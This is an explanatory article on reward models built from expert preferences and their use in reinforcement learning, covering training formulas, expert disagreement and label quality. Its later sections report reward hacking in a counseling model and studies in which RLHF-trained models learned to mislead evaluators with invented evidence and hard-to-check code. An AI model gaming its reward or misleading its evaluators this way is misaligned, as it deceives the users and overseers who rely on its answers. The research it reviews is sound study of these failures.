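# Reward models trained on expert preferences, and their use in reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks

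## How expert judgments become a training reward

Reward modeling is a way to train AI systems on tasks whose results no program can check. People compare or grade sample answers, one model learns to predict their judgments, and a second model is trained to produce answers that the first scores highly. Developers of general chatbots have mostly used ordinary paid raters, but for tasks such as counseling or fiction, some developers now use people trained in the field.

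Language models are programs that write text one fragment, or token, at a time. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually put it through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy.

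In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute: a program compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks as the current standard and observes that they allow much longer training than learned rewards do. But a reply to a client in distress has no answer key, and neither does a short story. Answers to such open-ended tasks differ in quality, sometimes enormously, and nobody knows how to write a program that detects the difference. A model can grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, but Baldo and colleagues argue that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. A reward model instead assumes that people can recognize quality they cannot spell out. Lambert's textbook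 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

### Why experts

A reward model learns the judgments of the people who labeled its data, and on many open-ended tasks ordinary raters misjudge important qualities of an answer, most clearly its factual accuracy. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) treats non-experts as unreliable judges of whether a long answer is correct, and describes hiring specialists in seven fields instead. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) caught fewer factual errors the more assertive an answer sounded.

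Expert writers and lay readers can prefer opposite things in fiction. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programs, and 131 lay judges compare excerpts by humans and by AI without knowing which was which. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases, while the lay judges preferred the AI excerpts. The lay judges cited flow and clarity, and the writers discussed narrative voice, syntax and the inner life of characters. The writers were not simply favoring human authors, since they chose the AI text 62% of the time once the models had trained on an author's complete works. Training the prompted AI with a reward model built on the lay judges' choices would have pushed it further toward prose the writers disliked.

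Experts may also agree with each other more than general readers do, which gives a reward model a more consistent standard to learn. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which covers a closely related experiment, reports agreement as kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. On writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among readers with graduate training in writing and 0.08 among 516 general readers. The general readers' labels reflect almost no shared standard, so a reward model trained on them can learn little more than an average of their tastes.

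Expert labels are still noisy. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined a public set of 10,461 comparisons, each with two votes from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. On the 2,885 items where each pair agreed internally, experts and crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These differences canceled out in the averages, and both groups produced the same ranking of six models. A reward model trains on individual labels, so the differences do not cancel out in the same way. Jha conjectures that the choice of annotators therefore carries over into reward models, but did not train any to test this.

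### Sampling answers and collecting labels

The full procedure has five steps: sample answers, collect labels, train the reward model, run reinforcement learning, and evaluate the result.

Suppose a client tells a counseling model that she has stopped answering her friends' calls. The policy produces two replies. Reply A lists ways to get back in touch, and reply B asks what goes through her mind when the phone rings. Developers prefer to sample such replies from the policy itself or a closely related model, because models differ in their phrasing and a reward model is more reliable on the kinds of phrasing it was trained on. Lambert considers this important but concedes that there is little public evidence for it.

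A psychologist then compares the replies and prefers B to A. This pairwise choice is the simplest expert label. The prompt, the two replies and the choice make up a preference pair. Because the choice is relative, the pair is usable even if both replies are poor. Many labeling interfaces also have the expert rate how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale or on an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Most developers discard this rating before training and keep only which reply the expert preferred.

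The psychologist might instead rate each reply on several dimensions. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, introduced a scheme with six dimensions, including how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions and how much unsolicited advice they gave. The wording of a dimension affects the quality of the label. Kumar and colleagues measured expert agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. The median was 0.69 for advice-giving, which readers can point to in the text, and 0.43 for whether the supporter demonstrated understanding. Developers can train a model to predict the ratings directly, or turn the ratings into preference pairs by matching the best-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

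Experts can also mark where an answer goes wrong, such as the one sentence in reply A that dismisses the client's feelings. Marked errors and ratings by dimension are both fine-grained labels, since each judges a part of the answer or one aspect of it. In an edit, the expert also rewrites the faulty sentence, and the new and old versions form a preference pair that differs only where the expert saw a fault. Experts can also write comments, giving their reasons in a sentence or a paragraph. Comments contain the most information but are the hardest labels to use, because the standard training formula has no term for them. Researchers can use them to train a model that writes out its own reasons, and to see what the experts were attending to. In general, labels that contain more information take experts longer to produce and need more processing afterward.

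### From choices to scores

Pairwise choices have to become a score for a single answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assigns each item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score r, the chance depends only on the gap between the two scores, d = r(A) − r(B):

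P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Each extra point multiplies the odds in favor of A by about 2.7.

The reward model learns its scores from the experts' choices. For each preference pair, the model scores both answers. The training algorithm then computes the loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the expert's actual choice.

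| Score gap in favor of A | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the expert chose A | Loss if the expert chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Confident errors produce the highest loss. They also produce the largest corrections, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap is proportional in magnitude to the probability the model assigned to the response the expert didn't choose. With a gap of 1 in A's favor, that probability is 0.27 if the expert chose A and 0.73 if the expert chose B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

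The formula represents disagreement among experts as a small gap between scores. If six experts in ten prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41, whether the other four consistently applied a different standard or simply made a mistake. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no prediction. A score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a score as the probability that an answer is right.

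The reward model is usually a language model whose next-token prediction layer has been replaced with a small layer that computes a single number from the model's internal state at the end of the answer. Lambert reports that developers commonly train for only one pass over the data, because reward models easily memorize their training pairs. To restore information about the strength of preference, Meta added a term to Llama 2's reward model loss that favored a wider gap between two answers' scores when annotators had expressed a stronger preference, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

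A model of this type is a scalar reward model, which outputs a number and no explanation. A generative reward model instead writes a judgment that ends with a verdict or a grade. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes in this second group both general language models given judging instructions and models specially trained as judges. People can inspect written judgments, and the judge can make use of experts' comments or a rubric. But written judgments are slower to produce, and a judge that sees two answers side by side may be sensitive to their order. When Jha swapped the order of the answers, three general-purpose language models reversed their verdicts on between 24% and 45% of items. A scalar model cannot make that mistake because it scores each answer separately. Lambert writes that generative models have also tended to score lower than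 scalar ones on tests of reward models. Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, but then they have no separate scorer for new answers.

### Training the policy against the score

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them in place of the experts, and the algorithm adjusts the policy before the next batch of prompts. This may repeat for hundreds or thousands of rounds, producing far more answers than a panel of experts could read.

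Suppose four replies to the client earn rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Because all four are positive, an update based on the raw rewards would make every reply more likely, and it would take many samples to favor the better ones. The algorithm avoids this by using the advantage, which is each reward minus the average for that prompt. The average here is 1.0, so the advantages are +1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The first reply becomes more likely, the last two become less likely, and the second contributes nothing to the update. Subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores, because any amount the reward model adds to all answers to a prompt cancels out.

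Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is named for this comparison within a group. The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would turn the +1.0 in the example into about +1.6. This is a problem when rewards are nearly tied. Rewards of 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.005 would yield exactly the same advantages as the example after the division, although a difference of a hundredth of a point in a learned reward is probably noise. Baldo and colleagues leave the division out.

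The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), computes advantages by training an additional model, often as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward at each token, then comparing the actual outcome with that estimate. GRPO saves memory by doing without this model, but it has to sample many answers per prompt. PPO also introduced a safeguard, which Lambert calls clipping, that GRPO inherits. The algorithm tracks how much more or less likely each token has become since the policy generated it. Once that ratio has moved past a set limit in the desired direction (say, 20% more likely), the token stops contributing to the update. This is meant to prevent any one batch from changing the policy drastically.

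Clipping limits single steps, but many small steps can still carry a policy a long way. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the policy as it was at the start and charge the trained version for departing from it. The measure of departure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities to every answer and grows as they part. In practice the algorithm samples text from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The complete objective, in Lambert's notation, is to maximize

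average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the price. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the frozen copy to write a certain reply, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the reply contributes a cost of 0.23. A gain in reward smaller than that is not worth having.

According to Lambert, many developers who train on verifiable rewards have switched off the KL penalty. A learned reward gives more reason to keep it, because the experts judged answers typical of the starting model, so the reward model has to extrapolate more as the policy moves away from that model.

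### Accuracy, calibration, robustness and reward hacking

Evaluation requires a reference judge that is more trustworthy than the reward model itself. Ideally this is a panel of experts reading new answers, but developers often use a stronger model or an external benchmark instead. They use the reference judge to test the reward model before training and the policy during and after training. In these tests, "a good reward model" can mean at least four different things.

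Accuracy is the easiest property of a reward model to measure. It is the share of answer pairs not used in training for which the model gives the higher score to the answer the expert chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The highest achievable accuracy is usually well below 100% because experts disagree. If experts split three to one on every pair, even a perfect model would match a newly recruited expert only 75% of the time.

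A reward model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often experts agree with it. Suppose that on 100 pairs the model's scores differ by 1, which means it predicts a 73% chance that experts will prefer the higher-scored answer. If it is calibrated, experts will agree with it on about 73 of those pairs. If they agree on only 60, it is overconfident by 13 points. Multiplying every score by 0.41 would fix this, since the gaps would shrink to 0.41 and the prediction to 60%. Accuracy would stay the same because the order within each pair would not change. The scale of the scores still matters in training, because doubling every score has the same effect on the objective as halving β. An overconfident reward model therefore weakens the restraint on the policy.

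Researchers summarize calibration in one figure by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between predicted and actual frequency, weighting each bin by its size. If 85 of a second set of 100 predictions made at 88% confidence were confirmed, that set's error of 3 points and the first set's 13 would average to an expected calibration error of 8 points. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, computed this error for reward models on RewardBench 2, a public test in which the model picks the best of four answers. Well-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though not always. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and exact instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks quality more closely where quality is a matter of degree. That would be encouraging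 for open-ended tasks, although the benchmark does not measure how professionals disagree about a counseling reply.

"Calibration" is also used more loosely to mean that a model's grades match those that experts give. This is a separate property from having calibrated probabilities. A model that grades every essay one point higher than the experts do, on a five-point scale, disagrees with them on every grade but still ranks the essays correctly. A model that assigns every pair a 50–50 probability is perfectly calibrated if the answers appear in random order, but its probabilities don't help anyone choose between the answers. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement on ratings when they found a median weighted kappa of 0.60 between experts and a language model judging empathy, slightly above the 0.58 among the experts themselves. That figure doesn't measure whether the model is right 73% of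 the time when it assigns a probability of 73%.

A reward model's robustness is how well it keeps agreeing with experts when the answers it scores change. Held-out pairs normally come from the same models and period as the training pairs, so a high score on them is evidence of agreement only on familiar answers. Zhong and colleagues attribute the weak robustness of reward models mainly to unfamiliar material. Material can be unfamiliar because the topic or writing style is new, or because each update shifts the policy's answers toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

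That last source of change is the most dangerous, because training favors answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. Reward hacking means raising the reward through features that do not make answers better. If psychologists happened to choose longer replies slightly more often, a reward model may reward length itself, and the policy can then raise its reward by padding its answers. This flaw hardly shows on ordinary test pairs. Overoptimization is the stage of training, visible in measured curves, at which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring resistance to hacking therefore requires a training run in which the reference judge also evaluates the policy's answers, not just a fixed set of pairs.

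Baldo and colleagues ran that test with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' annotations. The policy's reward climbed throughout training, while its score on an external counseling benchmark rose at first and then declined. They then added about 15,000 preference pairs aimed at the habits the policy had exploited, retrained the reward model and repeated the run. The first reward model was 78.5% accurate on test pairs and the second 78.6%. The second run ended the same way, with the policy relying on mostly different tricks.

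## Psychiatrists who disagree and raters who are misled: the limits of the human judgment being copied

A reward model could match its expert labels perfectly and still be a poor guide to quality if the labels were poor. This is hard for developers to detect on open-ended tasks, because the labels are often their only measure of quality.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested expert agreement in mental health, where raters share long professional training and mistakes can be fatal. They wrote messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them, and collected 360 replies from four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three certified psychiatrists rated every reply without knowing which model had written it.

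The rubric had eight factors, each rated on a five-point scale with a written description of every level. Two factors covered the severity and the likelihood of harm. The other six were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply conveyed the limits of an AI's role. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and some practice ratings, then rated the replies alone. The researchers interviewed each of them afterward.

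The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or inconsistency. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor. For a single psychiatrist's ratings, every factor was below 0.40. The pooled value was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation came from differences between the replies.

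| Factor | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the average of three | Psychiatrist A's mean rating | Psychiatrist C's mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 4.73 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.54 |

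By the standard formula, averaging about 32 psychiatrists' ratings would raise reliability on boundaries to 0.75, which counts as excellent. But the average is useful only if the psychiatrists are all trying to measure the same thing, and on boundaries they were not. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while psychiatrist A used 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 replies that A rated 4, C rated 163 a 2. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement, was −0.203. C barely distinguished between the replies, so the negative value doesn't mean that C ranked them in the opposite order from A.

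Raters also disagreed somewhat more where the stakes were higher. Ratings differed from the three raters' mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for replies that risked punishing ADHD behaviors. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, although in their figures disagreement was slightly larger for replies about hallucinations than for either.

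Jafari and colleagues explain the disagreement mostly from the interviews. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B asked whether it would lead the person to seek help or to close the chat. C stressed culture and circumstances, which an AI cannot see, and therefore gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. The researchers conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies rather than mistakes, and that longer joint training would mostly produce conformity. An average would then represent a standard that none of the three holds. For example, averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which the rubric defines as a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive, and neither psychiatrist saw the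 reply that way.

This explanation is plausible for boundaries, but the rubric probably made the dispute look worse. Level 2 combines the lack of a disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, while Level 4 combines a clear statement of the AI's role with a recommendation of professional care. A reply that recommends a doctor but doesn't disclose that it comes from an AI fits half of each. Asking about disclaimers and referrals separately would have left only the real dispute over whether the disclaimer matters.

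In Jafari and colleagues' rubric, a 5 on either of the two harm factors means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores, read literally, mean that C judged the replies safer than the other two psychiatrists did. Jafari and colleagues instead treat the scores as a sign that C saw the most danger, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted their own earlier ratings. Without that figure, it is difficult to separate a psychiatrist's philosophy from ordinary inconsistency.

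Training a reward model on preference pairs would avoid some of this disagreement, because both statistics count a difference in strictness as disagreement even when the raters put the replies in the same order. But A and B would still often choose differently between a warm reply and a careful one, since B's ratings for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90) and A's only loosely (0.40). C gave nearly every reply the same score for boundaries, so about 85% of the pairs built from those scores would be ties, which would give a reward model nothing to learn from.

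### What a label stands for

Whether to average the psychiatrists' ratings depends on why a developer wanted them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Its designers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened annotators for agreement with them. If a label isn't what the designers want, they can overrule it.

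Under the evidence model, annotators know something the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether a joke is offensive. So the designers have a reason to change their minds when annotators disagree with them.

Under the authority model, a judgment counts because of who made it. The annotators act like a small legislature, and their decision binds the designers to some degree even if it doesn't reflect any independent truth. Coyne thinks a single annotator could hardly have this authority, but a random or representative group might if the developer agrees to be bound by its decision.

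| Role of the annotators | Whom to choose | Is agreement a good check? | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Yes, both with the designers and with each other | Treat it as noise; a single verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant expertise | Yes, with each other | A majority verdict usually suffices |
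| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | No | Settle it by a fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point |

On factual questions, a majority vote can be more accurate than a single expert. If three experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. The gain disappears if they all learned the same mistake. When the goal is to measure a community's views, a 60–40 split is part of the result, and a majority verdict would erase it. A Bradley–Terry reward model can preserve the split, but only if the developer trains it on the individual votes rather than just the winner.

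Which of Coyne's models fits the psychiatrists depends on the factor they are rating. Correctness is largely a question of fact, so expertise and agreement both matter. The dispute over disclaimers looks more like a case where, in Coyne's terms, reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, so the evidence model does not apply. The authority model does not apply either, because three psychiatrists trained in the United States do not represent the public. That leaves the extension model, in which the company decides whether its product must announce that it is an AI, writes the rule into the annotators' instructions and takes responsibility for it. Coyne warns that companies may otherwise advertise their annotators' independence while keeping control of the outcome, which shifts blame for harmful answers onto people who did not make the final decision.

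That may overstate how much the dispute is about values, since part of it concerns consequences. A disclaimer might reduce overreliance, or it might drive away someone who has nobody else to talk to, and researchers could run a trial to find out which happens more often. People who grade philosophical arguments have no comparable trial to run.

Jafari and colleagues would rather preserve the disagreement, so they propose that experts declare their clinical framework before they start and that each rating be recorded with the standard behind it. A crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits people in danger. This keeps information that averaging would lose, but it only postpones the choice between frameworks, because reinforcement learning eventually needs one number for each answer. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how a general chatbot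 should choose a framework mid-conversation. Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each dimension of quality, but someone similarly has to decide how much each dimension counts.

### Labels sold as human

All these roles assume that the person paid for a judgment made it themselves. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by 404 Media in September, that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. The article draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors from projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. One said that dismissals for this happen "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which supplies annotators it describes as experts. Mercor told Cox that its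 contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

The article gives no rate, so the share of affected labels is unknown. Offenders are also hard to catch. According to Cox, one internal document tells the contractors who check others' work to judge the overall pattern and not to use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. The signs include repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Most of these signs appear only in writing, so a choice between two answers provides almost no evidence.

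A developer pays an expert for information that a chatbot lacks. A label copied from a chatbot contains none, and the developer could have got the chatbot's opinion directly for a fraction of the price. Copying can also make the data look better. Two annotators who paste the same pair into the same chatbot will usually agree, which improves the agreement statistics. The labels may also become easier for a reward model to predict, in which case its accuracy on test pairs would rise even though the data contained less human judgment.

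Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, designed a check for multiple-choice labels. The buyer of the labels has a language model answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within a group, an annotator gains a point for matching another annotator's answer to the same question and loses a point for matching that annotator's answer to a different question. An annotator who copies the model matches about equally often in both cases and scores near zero, while one who thinks about each question should match more often on the same question and score above zero. In tests with simulated cheaters, the method detected copying and guessing more robustly than the alternatives did. It is not guaranteed to detect annotators who form their own opinion and then blend in the model's.

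The method also uses agreement with colleagues to judge whether a rater is honest, which is risky when experts differ in principle. Psychiatrist C gave almost every reply a 2 for boundaries, so C's ratings would match a colleague's about as often when the two were rating different replies as when they were rating the same one. A sincere expert with a strict standard would therefore appear dishonest.

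Some bad labels come from people rather than chatbots. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Suppose people prefer answer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If 30% of the labels are reversed at random, A wins only 59% of the recorded comparisons and the best-fitting gap shrinks to 0.37. A still scores higher, so a test that only checks which answer scored higher may show little change.

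Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels in a public set of preference pairs and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between scores halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps left almost no signal, whereas reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This is worrying because a careless annotator is most likely to get the close calls wrong.

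Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than a random pick, as judged by the model trained on clean labels, yet its own scores for the chosen answers kept rising. Labels copied from a chatbot could be worse than random ones in one respect, because a chatbot's preferences lean the same way each time and the reward model would learn them as if they were the experts' taste.

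### Wrong answers that persuade

Honest raters can also be unreliable. Wu also asked 50 online participants to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On some trials, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. They were not specialists, and they could no longer see the two answers side by side. Even so, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a label reflects a considered judgment.

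A policy rewarded for human approval might learn to produce answers that people approve of by mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens under ordinary training, without anyone intending it. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025 and became a common citation for this danger.

To measure how often people were wrong, they needed tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program. They trained one reading policy against a general reward model, built from users' votes on chatbot answers, and another against a task-specific one, built from people's evaluations of such arguments. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed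 the problem's two easiest tests. They chose this rule because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

They then hired people to evaluate outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. In every setting, evaluators approved more of the outputs from after training, although those outputs were barely more correct.

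| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong human verdicts, before → after | Incorrect outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the wrong outputs were. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. Afterward its arguments were consistent, and it invented evidence that sounded more relevant. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by eye but passed the simple tests people ran. Evaluators spent slightly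 longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs than on those from before training, so they were not putting in less effort.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on these experiments and found a serious problem in the code. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the passages given to the policy to a small fraction of their length. Using GPT-4o as a judge, the researchers estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. In their reruns, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Because the policy could not learn to answer correctly,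 it could raise its reward only by making its arguments more persuasive.

They then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original.

They also removed the text again but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which confirms that the missing text had prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly. But reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. This suggests that the choice of model or prompt mattered too, although their summary attributes the hacking entirely to the missing text.

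According to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, the original team defended leaving out the text as a deliberate imitation of real evaluation, in which people lack the time to check long sources. An appendix to the original paper does show that the passage was not among the reward models' inputs. But the main text presents the setup as standard practice, and few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about a text it isn't given.

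This criticism does not overturn the human measurements, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat. People who had the passage did accept far more wrong answers from the trained models. Wen and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded only true correctness, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less there, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. But the claim that a sound, ordinary training process produced the effect in the reading task no longer holds, and the size of the effect is probably inflated. The programming result is unsettled because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and nobody reran that experiment with full ones. That experiment also used no learned reward model, so it is only indirect evidence of how such models fail.

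Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and that it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements on the same benchmark.

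For open-ended tasks, the faulty experiment may be more instructive than the repaired one. In the reading task, the developers only had to supply the missing passage. A psychiatrist who rates a single reply sees neither the patient's history nor what the patient does next. One of the three told Jafari and colleagues that the same reply might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that each rater had to imagine who was receiving it. Developers cannot add that information to the prompt, because nobody has it when the reply is labeled. A policy trained on these labels, such as the counseling model that Baldo and colleagues built from psychologists' annotations, can therefore earn reward by sounding right to a judge who cannot check, much as the reading model could without its passage.

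## Marking errors inside long answers instead of judging the whole

An expert who compares two long replies gives a single verdict, even if the better reply contains one dangerous sentence and the worse one is sound except for its opening. The reward model has to learn from many such verdicts which passages mattered. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 reward models on long answers and found that they still judge them poorly and that their performance varies with the length of the answer and the position of the error.

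People can instead mark errors where they occur, and developers can train a separate reward model for each type of error. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, called Fine-Grained RLHF, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their annotators were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and were not experts in any field. The team picked 15 workers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification test.

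### Three kinds of error

The workers judged answers to ambiguous factual questions, such as when the French joined the American Revolution. Each question came with a few Wikipedia passages containing the relevant facts. A small language model, T5-large, wrote the answers after training on 1,000 human-written examples. For each remaining training question, a worker marked the errors in one answer and then rewrote it without them. The dataset, QA-Feedback, has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

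| Error type | Unit | How often two workers agreed | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% |

Two workers rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a given sub-sentence or sentence contained an error, so the team adopted those units. The agreement figures are not corrected for chance. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time, and 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Wu and colleagues write that agreement was higher than for pairwise choices, but they don't report the agreement rate for those choices.

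Both kinds of label took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. In that time a worker could mark up one answer or compare four answers in all six possible pairs, so marking cost four times as much per answer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer comparison, in which annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers and 455 seconds to choose and also mark the passages they liked or disliked. Annotators probably spend most of that time reading.

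Annotators' agreement on exactly which passages to mark was negligible in that study too. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators may have skipped errors they would have acknowledged if asked. If so, the lack of a mark is only weak evidence that a sentence is correct. Wu and colleagues' reward models treat unmarked text as correct, which is reasonable only because the instructions told workers to find every error.

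For comparison, the team trained another reward model on the workers' whole-answer choices. It was only 57.2% accurate, barely better than guessing. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgments of long answers are more ambiguous, but the accuracy figures are not strictly comparable. About 68% of the fact model's training sentences had no error, so a model that always answered "no error" might score nearly as well as the fact model. The training pairs for completeness also came from a rule, which may be easier to predict than a person's choice. The rule ranked answers by how well they covered the passage sentences behind a worker's rewritten version.

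### Which token receives which reward

An ordinary reward model gives one score, which the training algorithm assigns to the last token of the answer. Fine-Grained RLHF gives a reward at the end of every unit that a reward model judges. The reward for token t is

r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t ends unit j of type k] × wₖ × Rₖ(j) − β × log(p(t) / p₀(t))

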